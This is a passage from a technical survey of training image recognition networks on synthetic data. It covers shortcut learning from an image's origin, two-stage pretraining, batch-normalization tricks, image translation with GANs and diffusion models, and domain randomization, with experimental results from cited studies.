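Bouvier and colleagues had proposed a related design in 2020. They minimise a measure of how much the labels of aligned features differ between the two domains, and control the alignment by giving each source image a weight that depends on its features. When they made the class proportions in the source very unequal, methods based on invariant features became much worse, while theirs remained robust. But their measure also needs target labels, so they use the network's predictions instead. A loss on unlabelled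 photographs can sharpen the boundary between two groups of images, but if the network has swapped the groups' labels, it will still misclassify every image in them.

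## Training on a mixture of synthetic and real images

Unsupervised adaptation goes wrong mostly because the photographs have no labels. With some labelled photographs, an engineer can train on synthetic and real images together, using the ordinary label loss on each. This removes the guesswork about labels, but if synthetic images are more common in some classes or settings than in others, the network can use an image's origin to guess its label.

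### Origin as a clue to the label

Suppose a network must tell landbirds from waterbirds. Its training set has 1,000 real photographs of landbirds, 950 on land and 50 on water, and 1,000 of waterbirds, 950 on water and 50 on land. The network could classify 1,900 of the 2,000 photographs correctly using only the background. To prevent this, an engineer generates 900 images of landbirds on water and 900 of waterbirds on land.

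| Background | Real landbirds | Real waterbirds | Synthetic landbirds | Synthetic waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 950 | 50 | 0 | 900 |
| Water | 50 | 950 | 900 | 0 |

Each background now has 950 birds of each kind, so the background alone does not predict the class. But synthetic images contain traces that a network can detect, and background and origin together do predict the class. On land, a real image almost always shows a landbird and a synthetic one always shows a waterbird. On water, the classes are swapped. A network that follows this rule is right on 950 + 950 + 900 + 900 = 3,700 of the 3,800 images, or 97.4%.

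The rule misclassifies every real landbird on water and every real waterbird on land, the cases the engineer wanted to fix. In use, every image is a photograph, so the rule reduces to the original one, that land means landbird. A network that classified by the bird could be right on all 3,800 images, which would give it a lower label loss. But the rule is wrong on only 100 of them, and the background may be much easier to learn than the shape of a beak.

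Adding the same number of synthetic images to every group does not remove the clue either. With 450 synthetic images in each of the four groups, the background does not help predict the label of a synthetic image, but it still predicts the label correctly for 95% of the real ones. A network that classifies photographs by the background and synthetic images by the bird is again right on 3,700 of the 3,800 images.

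Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, proved that adding synthetic images can never remove the clue completely. Let $Y$ be the class, $B$ the background and $G$ the origin. Their theorem applies if one class has more real images on background $b$ than on $b'$, and another class has fewer. Every dataset $\bar D$ that results from adding synthetic images then satisfies

$$P_{\bar D}(Y \mid B, G) \neq P_{\bar D}(Y),$$

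so background and origin together always carry some information about the class.

Adding synthetic images cannot make background and origin together carry no information about the type of bird. That would require the ratio of landbirds to waterbirds to be the same among real images on land as among real images on water. These ratios are 950 to 50 and 50 to 950, and synthetic images don't change them.

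The theorem is about the dataset, so it does not show that a network will use the clue. It also does not rule out two solutions that add no images. The engineer could discard 900 photographs from each common group, leaving only 200, or give the rare photographs more weight during training.

### Pretraining on synthetic images, then fine-tuning on real ones

Qraitem and colleagues propose training on synthetic and real images in separate stages. The network first trains on a synthetic set with equal numbers of images for every combination of class and background, then on real images alone. All images within a stage have the same origin, so origin cannot help the network predict the class.

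They tested this with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. They generated the synthetic images with Stable Diffusion 1.4, using prompts that named both the class and the background. One of their three datasets, SpuCo Animals, contains landbirds, waterbirds, big dogs and small dogs, and each class has a typical background that appears in 95% to 99.9% of its real images. The table gives accuracy on photographs, averaged over these levels of imbalance. The worst group is the combination of class and background with the lowest accuracy.

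| Training | Worst group | Average over groups |
|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 30.6 | 68.1 |
| Balanced synthetic images only | 51.2 | 77.0 |
| Mixed, synthetic images fill the rare groups | 59.5 | 75.6 |
| Mixed, equal synthetic images in every group | 48.9 | 76.8 |
| Real first, then synthetic | 59.6 | 82.8 |
| Synthetic first, then real | 72.6 | 83.4 |

The two-stage method beat both kinds of mixing by at least 13 percentage points on the worst group. With a vision transformer, on photographs of smiling and unsmiling faces, it scored 82.8%, while the better kind of mixing scored 64.9%.

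The table also suggests that avoiding the origin clue explains only part of the two-stage method's advantage. Training on real images first and synthetic images second keeps them apart just as well, yet it did no better on the worst group than adding synthetic images to the rare groups. Qraitem and colleagues suspect that a network trained in this order overfits to the synthetic images. If so, part of the two-stage method's advantage comes from finishing on real images, which would help even if there were no shortcut to avoid.

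The balance of the synthetic set matters too. On the faces, where the real data linked smiling to gender, the worst group scored 58.9% without synthetic images and 82.3% after balanced pretraining. It scored 77.6% when the prompts left out gender, because Stable Diffusion's images were unbalanced. It still scored 69.6% after pretraining on synthetic images with the same bias as the real ones, so nearly half of the gain did not depend on balance.

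The second stage can bring the bias back, because the real images still have it. Qraitem and colleagues therefore also tried methods that give rare groups more weight. These methods raised worst-group accuracy, averaged over the three datasets, by about 3 points for the two-stage approach and from 52.6% to 69.0% for the mixture with equal numbers of synthetic images in every group. The mixture's result was still slightly below that of the two-stage approach without weighting (70.3%). A mixture has twice as many groups to balance, because each combination of class and background comes in a real and a synthetic version, and some of these groups are very small.

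### Whether origin-invariant features would block the shortcut

Adversarial training removes an image's origin from the features, and in the bird example there is a good argument that this would also remove the shortcut. Landbirds on land are always real, so features that describe both the bird and the background reveal the origin. The adversarial loss would push the network to discard one of the two. Because the background alone does not predict the label, the label loss should make the network keep the bird.

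But the network could also keep the shortcut in features that don't reveal an image's origin. Suppose the feature extractor detects the origin internally but outputs only a single number, which is 1 for real images on land and synthetic images on water, and 0 otherwise. Half of the real images and half of the synthetic ones get a 1, so a domain classifier that receives only this number can do no better than chance. Yet a bird classifier that uses the number as a shortcut is right on 3,700 of the 3,800 images. Aligning the features class by class would hardly help, because 95% of real landbirds and 100% of synthetic landbirds get a 1.

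Origin-invariant features therefore do not guarantee that a network avoids the shortcut, and only an experiment could show whether it does. Qraitem and colleagues did not run one, and their closest evidence is a set of two-dimensional plots of the features. After mixed training, real and synthetic images formed separate clusters, and after two-stage training they lay closer together. The plots suggest that networks without the shortcut have more similar features for the two kinds of image, but not that forcing the features to be similar would remove the shortcut.

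### Normalizing the two kinds of image separately

Other methods let the network process synthetic and real images differently, usually in the batch normalization layers, because the means and variances these layers use can differ between the two kinds of image.

Suppose a channel has a mean of 4 and a variance of 4 on synthetic images, and a mean of 3 and a variance of 1 on photographs. In a batch with equal numbers of both, the mean is 3.5. The variance is 2.5 + 0.25 = 2.75, the average of the two variances plus the variance between the two means. After normalization, the average photograph has the value (3 − 3.5)/√2.75 = −0.30, and the average synthetic image has +0.30. The channel's values therefore still differ by origin after the shared batch normalization layer, and the running mean and variance stored in that layer are wrong for photographs.

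In *Diversify, Don't Fine-Tune* (2023), Yu, Zhu and colleagues gave synthetic images their own batch normalization layers and shared all the other weights. In the example, both averages become 0 and both variances become 1. This matches each channel's mean and variance across synthetic and real images without an alignment loss, but each set of layers also learns its own $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which can make them differ again. After training, photographs pass through the layers for real images.

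Yu and colleagues trained on 2.4 million generated images and ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs. They used a language model to write prompts that varied the surroundings, lighting, camera angle and artistic style. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet photographs.

| Network | Real only | Mixed, shared normalization | Mixed, separate normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.74 | 78.32 | 78.93 |
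| ResNet-101 | 79.01 | 79.92 | 80.34 |
| ResNet-152 | 79.28 | 80.43 | 81.05 |

Separate normalization added 0.4 to 0.6 points, and the generated images added 0.9 to 1.6 points. The smallest vision transformer, which has no batch normalization layers to separate, also gained from the images, rising from 78.97% to 81.32%.

These experiments do not show whether separate normalization protects against the bird shortcut. It could make the shortcut easier to learn, since the network has layers that respond to land differently in synthetic images. Yu and colleagues did run one test in which an image's origin was a clue to its class. They removed ImageNet photographs until the most common class had 1,300 and the rarest only 6 or 7, then added 2.4 million generated images. Photographs in this training set therefore almost never showed a rare class. Even so, a ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 33.31%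 to 39.74% on the rare classes and from 78.99% to 81.61% on the common ones. Accuracy on the rare classes was still much lower, but the origin clue may not be the reason, since the network had hardly any photographs of them.

Batch normalization can also be corrected after training. Besnier, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *This Dataset Does Not Exist*, trained a ResNet-18 only on images from BigGAN, a generator of that period. They then passed unlabelled photographs through the finished network and updated the stored averages of every normalization layer,

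$$\bar\mu \leftarrow \alpha\,\mu_{\text{batch}} + (1-\alpha)\,\bar\mu ,$$

and likewise for the variances, where $\alpha$ is a small constant. This needs no labels and no gradients, and the network's weights stay as they were.

On photographs from ten ImageNet classes, the correction raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.4%, compared with 88.4% for a network trained on the same number of photographs. The correction also added 3.8 to 5.6 points when Besnier and colleagues combined it with their other two methods, which generated harder images and replaced half the training images in every epoch. The test set had only 500 photographs, so the exact gains are uncertain, but accuracy rose in all four comparisons. Mixed training leaves less to correct because the stored averages already reflect some photographs.

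### How many synthetic images in each batch

Synthetic images are easy to generate, so they can outnumber real ones. If they do, and the training program draws images at random from the combined set, the network learns mostly from synthetic images. A sampling ratio sets the proportion of synthetic images used in training, regardless of how many there are.

Yu and colleagues drew about half of the images in each batch from the synthetic set, and found that a share of 70% lowered accuracy. They also gave synthetic images a weight $\lambda$ in the loss:

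$$L = L_{\text{real}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{synthetic}} .$$

They chose $\lambda = 0.6$, but accuracy hardly changed unless $\lambda$ fell below about 0.2. The share of synthetic images thus mattered more than their weight.

With the share fixed, accuracy rose until there were six synthetic images for every real one, then stayed level. Azizi and colleagues had earlier found that accuracy fell as generated images outnumbered real ones, by 2.69 points at nine generated images per real one. Yu and colleagues attribute that decline to the generator, which was fine-tuned on ImageNet and may have produced less varied images. They could not check this because the generator is not public. Their own recipe also differed in sampling and normalization, so the comparison does not show which change prevented the decline.

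The best share of synthetic images was lower in object detection. In *Gen2Det*, Suri, Xiao and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model to repaint the labelled objects in real photographs, keeping their boxes and class names. They trained a Mask R-CNN detector on LVIS, a dataset with 1,203 classes, many of them rare. Real images alone gave an average precision of 22.29, and combining the two sets lowered it to 20.75. Making each batch either entirely real or entirely synthetic, with a 20% chance of a synthetic one, raised it to 23.49.

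Removing bad images and ignoring unreliable regions raised it further, to 24.42. With this full system they also varied the chance of a synthetic batch:

| Chance of a synthetic batch | 0 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 22.29 | 23.23 | 24.42 | 23.42 | 23.28 | 22.52 |

At 50%, the share that worked best for Yu and colleagues, almost all of the gain disappeared. One likely reason is that repainted objects often don't match their bounding boxes, whereas an image for classification only has to show the right object somewhere. An engineer with some labelled photographs can set a few aside and test several ratios on them, which is safer than copying a ratio from another task.

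### Penalizing reliance on the background

The bird shortcut depends on both the background and the image's origin, so a network that ignores the background cannot use it. Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026) train networks directly to ignore the background in *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*. In their provenance loss, "provenance" means which pixels come from the target object, not whether the image is synthetic.

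Let $f_y(x)$ be the network's score for the correct class, and let the mask $M$ be 1 on the pixels of the object and 0 elsewhere. The gradient $\nabla_x f_y(x)$ gives the effect of a small change in each pixel on the score. The loss is

$$L_{\text{prov}} = \big\| (1-M) \odot \nabla_x f_y(x) \big\|^2 ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Take an image with two pixels, one on the bird and one on the water, and a score of 3 × bird + 2 × water. The gradient is (3, 2), the mask is (1, 0), and the loss is 2² = 4. Lowering the weight on the water to 0.5 reduces the loss to 0.25, while the weight on the bird costs nothing. Training adds this loss, times a small constant, to the usual label loss.

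The mask comes from the way the image was made, so nobody has to draw it. In Nagano and colleagues' classification experiments, a generative model changed the surroundings of real photographs and left the animal unchanged. They compared each edited photograph with its original and treated the pixels that had changed a lot as background. They built on ALIA, an earlier method that adds such edited photographs to the training set, and used an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50. Their datasets were CUB, which has 200 species of birds; iWildCam, which has photographs of wild animals from cameras around the world; and Waterbirds, the task from the example above.

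| Training | CUB | iWildCam | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs only | 70.8 | 75.0 | 62.2 |
| With edited photographs (ALIA) | 71.7 | 83.5 | 71.4 |
| With edited photographs and provenance loss | 72.0 | 84.4 | 80.7 |

The loss added 9.3 points on Waterbirds, where the background is designed to mislead the network, and less than a point on the other two datasets. This is what one would expect if the loss works by making the network rely less on the background.

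A separate experiment supports this explanation. A model learned to locate birds after training only on class names. The synthetic images came from CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another, so the mask recorded which photograph each pixel came from. Accuracy was 62.3% without the loss and 65.1% with it. It fell to 60.5% with a random mask and was 61.1% with a penalty on the whole image, so the gain depends on penalizing the right pixels. The masks need not be perfect, though, since enlarging or shrinking the object region by 30% in the classification experiments lowered accuracy by less than one point.

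The loss requires a gradient of a gradient, which raised memory use from 10 to 14 gigabytes in the CutMix experiment and made each epoch about 7% slower. The loss also measures only the effect of tiny changes, so a network could be insensitive to small changes in the water and still change its answer when land replaces the water. The method also needs a mask, which a renderer supplies automatically but a model that generates a whole picture from a text prompt does not.

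### When added synthetic images help

Most of the studies so far used generators trained on huge outside collections, so some of their gains may come from that outside data, as Geng and colleagues' comparison with retrieved photographs suggests. Two recent studies avoid this by training the generator only on the photographs used to train the classifier.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation*, measured how many generated images it takes to replace one photograph in training. A ResNet-110 trained on 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10 reached 74.20% accuracy. Adding 5,000 more photographs raised this to 83.56%, and adding 10,000 generated images instead raised it to 83.66%. Adding 25,000 generated images gave 86.17%, still less than the 87.29% from adding 10,000 photographs. Each further generated image therefore adds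 less, and the number needed to replace one photograph rises from about 2 to more than 2.5.

Wang and colleagues fitted a formula to such results. With $n$ original photographs, the number of generated images that equals $r$ extra photographs on CIFAR-10 is roughly

$$n \times 0.88^{\,n/5000} \times \big(2.53^{\,r/n} - 1\big).$$

For $n = 5{,}000$ and $r = 10{,}000$, the formula gives about 23,800 images, which is slightly too few, since even 25,000 were not enough in the experiment. For $r = 5{,}000$ it gives 6,700, but in the experiment it took nearly 10,000. The formula captures the trend but is unreliable for planning. Adding 50,000 generated images to the full set of 50,000 photographs still raised accuracy from 93.42% to 95.35%. On the 100-class subset of ImageNet, whose photographs are harder to imitate, doubling the full training set with generated images raised accuracy by only 0.71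 points.

Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, found that adding synthetic images sometimes helped classifiers and sometimes hurt them. They tested four generators with four classifiers, all trained from scratch, on six datasets. The table shows some of their results on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with one added image per photograph. The VAE (variational autoencoder) makes blurry pictures, and DDPM and VP-SDE are two closely related kinds of diffusion model. In the last column, the added images are real photographs with changes such as rotations and colour shifts.

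| Classifier | Real only | + VAE | + DDPM | + VP-SDE | + altered photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 76.66 | 72.62 | 75.93 | 75.85 | 76.85 |
| ViT | 58.69 | 58.97 | 63.06 | 63.07 | 61.29 |
| Swin-T | 58.66 | 58.63 | 63.93 | 64.47 | 61.41 |
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 41.92 | 42.48 | 47.32 | 51.43 | 46.55 |

ResNet-18, the strongest classifier, lost accuracy with every generator, and the weakest gained the most. But when Kua and Song gave ResNet-18 only a fifth of the photographs, adding VP-SDE images raised its accuracy from 51.07% to 55.39%. So generated images seem to help most when a classifier still has much to learn from its data.

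Some of the gain comes from longer training. Kua and Song fixed the number of passes through the training set, so a network with eight added images per photograph takes nine times as many steps as one trained on photographs alone. Altered photographs add the same number of steps and reached most of the largest gains without any generator. Studies that report a gain from generated images should compare it with the gain from altered photographs.

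The two studies report different results for strong convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues' ResNet-110 gained about 2 points from adding one generated image per photograph, while Kua and Song's ResNet-18 lost up to half a point with images from the diffusion models. The ResNet-18 started higher, at 94.85%, so it had less room to improve. The generators and training recipes also differed, and neither study isolates the cause.

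Kua and Song tried to explain their results with a bound on the classifier's excess error. With $n$ photographs and $\alpha$ generated images per photograph, two of its terms are

$$\frac{2\alpha}{1+\alpha}\, d_{TV} \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{(1+\alpha)\,n}} ,$$

up to constant factors, where $\delta$ is again the accepted chance that the bound fails. The total variation distance $d_{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the real and generated distributions give to any set of images. More generated images increase the cost of this difference and reduce the error from having too little data.

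With the 45,000 photographs that Kua and Song used from CIFAR-10 and $\delta = 0.05$, the data term is 0.8 percentage points. Adding eight generated images per photograph reduces it to 0.3 but raises the term that depends on $d_{TV}$ to at least 5 points, because $d_{TV}$ is at least 0.03 even for their best generator, VP-SDE. The bound gets worse, yet the ViT's accuracy rose from 85.44% to 92.73% with these images, so Kua and Song use the bound only to interpret trends.

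Their estimate of $d_{TV}$ is more useful than the bound. They measured each classifier's error on real and on generated images, and took the largest gap. Generators with a larger gap tended to help less on five of the six datasets. But the true distance may be far larger than this estimate. Wang and colleagues trained a network to tell real CIFAR-10 images from generated ones, and it was right more than 98% of the time, which implies a $d_{TV}$ of at least 2 × 0.98 − 1 = 0.96 for their generator. Training on those generated images still improved their classifiers, so evidently only the differences that change a classifier's answers reduce its accuracy.

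Wang and colleagues also plotted the features of a classifier trained on its ten classes using only photographs, and the real and generated images overlapped considerably. So a network can be able to detect an image's origin but represent it only weakly when origin doesn't help with the task. In Qraitem and colleagues' biased mixtures, where origin did help, the real and generated images formed separate clusters. However, the two studies used different datasets and generators, and two-dimensional plots can mislead. Training a domain classifier on the features before and after mixing would measure how much the separation changes.

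## Changing the images instead of the features

Mixed training requires some labelled photographs. Engineers who have none can still change the synthetic images before training. They can translate the images to look like photographs, randomize their appearance so widely that photographs fall within the range, or render them so realistically that little difference remains. The network then trains with the ordinary label loss.

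### Translation with adversarial networks

Translation moves the adversary from the features to the pixels. A generator $G$ changes a synthetic image, and a discriminator $D$ learns to tell the results from photographs. Bousmalis, Silberman and colleagues (2016) introduced an early version, PixelDA, in *Unsupervised Pixel-Level Domain Adaptation with Generative Adversarial Networks*. Its generator receives a synthetic image $x_s$ and some random numbers $z$, and a classifier $T$ trains on the output with the original label. The objective is

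$$\min_{G,T}\;\max_{D}\;\; \alpha L_d + \beta L_t + \gamma L_c, \qquad L_d = \mathbb{E}\big[\log D(x_t)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(x_s,z))\big)\big],$$

where $D$ outputs the probability that an image is a photograph. $L_t$ is the classifier's cross-entropy on the translated and the original synthetic images. $L_c$ compares the object's pixels before and after translation, using the renderer's mask. It rises less when the whole object gets brighter than when its parts change relative to one another, and it ignores the background.

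On LINEMOD's small objects, PixelDA had an average angle error of 23.5°, less than half that of Domain Separation Networks. But Bousmalis and colleagues used about 1,000 labelled photographs to choose their settings, and a network trained only on 1,000 labelled photographs had an error of 25.3°. Adding those photographs to PixelDA's training reduced its error to 13.3°.

SimGAN, from *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training* by Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues (2016), preserves the content more simply. Its generator $R$ minimises

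$$-\log\big(1 - D(R(x_s))\big) + \lambda\, \| R(x_s) - x_s \|_1 ,$$

where $D$ is now the probability that an image is synthetic, and the last term adds up the changes to all the pixels. Shrivastava and colleagues also made training more stable in two ways. Their discriminator classifies small patches separately, so the generator gains less by exaggerating a single feature. And half of the generated images in each of the discriminator's batches come from a store of earlier outputs, which keeps old artefacts from returning.

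They tested SimGAN on estimating the direction of a person's gaze, using 1.2 million rendered eyes and 214,000 real ones without labels. A network trained on the raw renderings came within 7 degrees of the true direction on 62.3% of the test photographs, and four times as many renderings raised this only to 64.9%. Training on translated renderings gave 69.4%, and four times as many gave 87.2%. Extra renderings helped far more after translation. The small gain without it fits Tang and Jia's finding that more renderings of the same kind add little.

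A rendered eye differs from a photographed one mainly in skin texture and noise, so a penalty on every changed pixel does little harm. Game streets differ more. Hoffman, Tzeng and colleagues (2017) tried SimGAN on the step from GTA5 to Cityscapes, where it failed to converge and did worse than no adaptation. Their own method, *CyCADA*, replaces the pixel penalty with a cycle. A second generator $G'$ turns photographs into game images, and

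$$L_{\text{cyc}} = \mathbb{E}\,\| G'(G(x_s)) - x_s \|_1 + \mathbb{E}\,\| G(G'(x_t)) - x_t \|_1 .$$

The first generator may now change any pixel by any amount, as long as the second generator can undo the change. CyCADA adds a semantic loss, which rises when translating an image changes the class predicted by a frozen classifier trained on the synthetic images. It also aligns the features adversarially.

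A 26-layer segmentation network reached an mIoU on Cityscapes of 21.7 without adaptation, 31.7 with feature alignment, 37.0 with translation and 39.5 with both. Training on labelled photographs gave 67.4. But translation did not always help more than alignment. In adaptation from house numbers to MNIST digits, translation alone raised accuracy only from 67.1% to 70.3%, and adding feature alignment raised it to 90.4%.

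### How translation can break the labels

A translated image keeps its old label, so the label becomes wrong if the content changes. The adversarial loss can encourage such changes. In the car and bus example of label shift, a generator that matches the photographs perfectly has to turn four in five buses into cars, and these keep the label "bus". Unlike with feature alignment, an engineer can look at the images and notice the problem.

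The cycle does not prevent such swaps, because one generator can turn 3s into 8s and the other can turn them back. When Hoffman and colleagues removed the semantic loss, house numbers became convincing MNIST digits of the wrong class, and the second generator restored the originals. With the semantic loss but no cycle, some digits still changed class because the frozen classifier made mistakes. In PixelDA, classes could also be swapped when Bousmalis and colleagues trained the classifier only on translated images, and accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 22 points. Training on the original images as well reduced this to 2 points.

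On street scenes, Hoffman and colleagues did not have enough memory to use the semantic loss, and the generator often added a hood ornament at the bottom of the image. This was harmless, but larger changes do damage. In *A Framework for Low-Effort Training Data Generation for Urban Semantic Segmentation*, Kalšan, Zavadski and colleagues (2025) tested EnCo, a method that was supposed to paint streets from label maps but learned to ignore the maps. A network trained on its images scored 29.1 on Cityscapes, while one trained on the untranslated renderings scored 61.7. Kalšan and colleagues suspect that the synthetic and real cameras had different viewpoints, so a discriminator could easily tell any image that followed its map from a real one.

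Other systems use the task to check the translated images. According to *Sim2real Image Translation Enables Viewpoint-Robust Policies from Fixed-Camera Datasets* (2026), GraspGAN, which translates simulated images for robots, also trains its generator to reproduce the simulator's segmentation and preserve the information a grasp predictor needs. RetinaGAN checks its translations with an object detector, which must first be trained on thousands of labelled images.

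### Diffusion models and limited editing

Kalšan and colleagues' own method keeps only the label map of each rendered image. They first fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on unlabelled Cityscapes photographs so that it learned their look. They then trained it to follow label maps, using maps that the segmentation network HRDA had predicted for the same photographs. For each synthetic map they generated ten images, kept three, and relabelled them with HRDA.

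The table shows the Cityscapes mIoU of SegFormer networks trained on five versions of this pipeline's sources, or on their translations. CycleGAN uses the adversarial and cycle losses without CyCADA's additions.

| Synthetic dataset | Original images | CycleGAN | Kalšan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| VEIS | 34.5 | 65.6 | 74.4 |
| SHIFT | 47.8 | 63.8 | 70.6 |
| GTA5 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 70.8 |
| Synscapes | 55.0 | 70.3 | 73.6 |
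| UrbanSyn | 61.7 | 71.0 | 73.0 |

One person made VEIS in a day, and Kalšan and colleagues conclude that simple scenes plus a diffusion model can replace laborious rendering. The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because the VEIS result depends on the laborious datasets that VEIS is meant to replace. HRDA labelled the translated images in both of the last two columns, and it had been trained on GTA5, Synscapes, UrbanSyn and unlabelled Cityscapes photographs. HRDA itself scores 75.9.

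Relabelling the generated images helped much more than selecting the best ones. When Kalšan and colleagues kept the original labels, with one image per map, the score fell from 72.8 to 59.2 on VEIS and from 72.9 to 66.4 on UrbanSyn. The model had sometimes generated a train where the map specified a bus. The datasets also define classes differently, since GTA5 counts a pickup as a truck and Synscapes counts it as a car. Choosing the best three of ten images gave 74.4 on VEIS, compared with 74.2 for three random ones. But relabelling gives up the exact labels that were the main reason to render images.

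Zang, Hu and Song (2026) instead restrict what the generator can change. Their *FD-DB* has two branches. The first predicts an image's white balance, exposure, contrast, saturation, blur and grain, and applies these settings to the whole picture. Such edits cannot turn a bus into a train. The second branch is a free translation network, but only its fine detail reaches the output:

$$y = y_{\text{edit}} + g\,\big(y_{\text{free}} - \text{LP}(y_{\text{free}})\big).$$

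LP blurs an image, so the bracket contains only the detail that blurring removes, and $g$ controls how much of that detail is included. Training suppresses this detail until the camera settings are stable.

Five losses train the generator. An adversarial loss on small patches makes the output look real. A contrastive loss makes each output patch resemble the input patch at the same place more than it resembles other patches. A third loss keeps the blurred output close to the blurred $y_{\text{edit}}$, a fourth discourages the free branch from altering real photographs, and a fifth limits extreme camera settings.

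Zang and colleagues tested segmentation on YCB-V, which contains photographs of 21 household objects.

| Training images | mIoU on photographs |
|---|---|
| Synthetic | 27.7 |
| Synthetic, then 100 photographs | 49.4 |
| Synthetic with camera settings adjusted | 57.2 |
| Synthetic, free branch only | 62.8 |
| Synthetic, both branches | 65.3 |
| Photographs | 70.2 |

Six adjustments to the whole image closed 69% of the gap, and both branches together closed 89%. The renderings show the same 21 objects as the photographs, so the remaining difference was probably mostly in appearance. Adjusting the camera settings would not reduce the content gap between GTA5 and Cityscapes.

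*Sim2real Image Translation Enables Viewpoint-Robust Policies from Fixed-Camera Datasets* reports that older adversarial generators remain competitive with diffusion models. It suggests that the variety of a diffusion model's outputs is a disadvantage when the input already determines the content.

### Randomizing the appearance

Domain randomization, which Tobin and colleagues introduced in 2017, varies the simulated scenes so much that reality is one more variation to the network (Broda, Schnerring and colleagues, *Bridging the sim2real gap*, 2025). Tobin and colleagues greatly reduced the gap this way, though their detector only had to find simple geometric shapes. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) varies backgrounds, irrelevant objects on the table, camera position, lighting and table height.

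In terms of the theory of Odunlami and colleagues, randomization increases coverage. No single image has to be realistic, but the range has to include images like the photographs. A wider range makes those images rarer, which weakens the guarantee.

Some tasks need little realism. Nikolenko cites work by Mayer and colleagues on optical flow, the task of estimating how each point moves between two video frames. Pictures of chairs pasted onto photographs were good enough for training, although simulating the actual camera's blur and lens distortion improved the results.

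Bousmalis and colleagues compared a very simple kind of randomization with translation, using colour images without depth. They placed the LINEMOD renderings either on black or on random crops of ImageNet photographs, and trained networks with and without PixelDA.

| Training images | Objects recognised | Angle error |
|---|---|---|
| Black background | 47.3% | 89.2° |
| Random photographs as background | 91.2% | 50.2° |
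| Black background, translated | 94.2% | 55.7° |
| Random photographs as background, translated | 97.0% | 36.8° |

They write that the backgrounds made little difference to their model, but adding them cut its angle error by 19 degrees. Without translation the effect was very large, and random backgrounds alone gave a lower angle error than translation alone.

Randomization can also work on finished images. Schwonberg and Gottschalk (2025) review such methods in *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation*. One such method, PASTA, applies a Fourier transform, which describes an image by the strength (amplitude) and position (phase) of waves of each frequency. PASTA randomly changes the amplitudes, most strongly at high frequencies, where synthetic images tend to differ most from photographs, and then converts the result back into an image. The labels still fit because PASTA keeps the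 phases, which largely determine the outlines.

Many style methods use adaptive instance normalization, or AdaIN. For each feature channel, they replace the mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ of the synthetic image with those of a style image, $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$:

$$\text{AdaIN}(a) = \sigma_s\,\frac{a - \mu_c}{\sigma_c} + \mu_s .$$

If the synthetic image has mean 4 and standard deviation 2, and the style has mean 3 and standard deviation 1, then a value of 6 becomes 1 × (6 − 4)/2 + 3 = 4. The pattern across the image stays the same, but its overall level and contrast change. The styles may come from paintings or ImageNet photographs, or an adversary may search for the styles on which the network performs worst.

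With a ResNet-101 trained on GTA5, PASTA scores 45.3 on Cityscapes, and TLDR, which takes styles from ImageNet, scores 47.6. Tsai and colleagues' adversarial method, which also used unlabelled Cityscapes photographs, scored 42.4 with the same kind of feature extractor, although the training recipes differ. Schwonberg and Gottschalk object that methods like TLDR use real images, which domain generalization is supposed to do without.

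Robot researchers have also translated images in the other direction, from real to synthetic. According to *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), RCAN learns to turn randomized renderings into a clean, standard rendering, then does the same to camera images when the robot is in use. A robot using RCAN succeeded in 70% of real grasps without real training data. After training on 5,000 real grasps, it reached 91%, comparable to a system trained on 580,000.

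### Invariance from consistency

Randomized images can also train a network to ignore appearance directly. An engineer makes two versions of a synthetic image, $x$ and $\tilde x$, with the same content but different styles, and adds a loss that compares the predictions:

$$L_{\text{cons}} = \sum_y p_y(x)\,\log\frac{p_y(x)}{p_y(\tilde x)} .$$

If the network gives "bus" a probability of 90% on one version of an image and 60% on the other, with "train" as the only alternative, the loss is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23. Identical predictions give a loss of zero. Other methods compare features instead of predictions. DRPC, for example, averages the features of several styles of an image and moves each version's features towards that average.

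Suppose one feature measures colour saturation and another responds to the outline of a bus. Saturation differs between the two randomized versions of an image, so training weakens that feature's influence. The outline feature is the same in both and incurs no loss. The network thus becomes insensitive to whatever the randomization changes, without a domain classifier or any photographs. Because each pair shows the same objects, training cannot match one class's features to another's, and the class proportions do not matter.

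However, if every version of an image contains the same trace of the renderer, the consistency loss does not remove that trace from the features, and a domain classifier could still use it to identify the image's origin. Randomizing too much is also risky, since a network that ignores colour can distinguish a red traffic light from a green one only by position.

### Rendering that leaves less to adapt

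In the table from Kalšan and colleagues, scores for the untranslated datasets range from 34.5 for VEIS to 61.7 for UrbanSyn. UrbanSyn has only 7,539 images, less than a third as many as GTA5, but scores 14.5 points higher. Its images are more realistic, but they also resemble Cityscapes more closely, so the higher score could come from realism, content or both.

Faces suit rendering because they vary much less than streets. In 2021 Wood and colleagues trained networks only on rendered faces to locate facial landmarks and label the parts of a face, and these networks were as accurate as ones trained on photographs. In 2025 Saleh and colleagues did the same for images of people in DAViD, training networks to estimate depth and surface direction and to separate the person from the background.

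Synthetic and human labels follow different conventions, which complicates such tests. A renderer assigns every point of a face to a part exactly, while an annotator has to decide where a nose ends. A network can therefore lose points for predictions that are correct by the renderer's convention. Wood and colleagues added a small network that converts predictions to the annotators' conventions.

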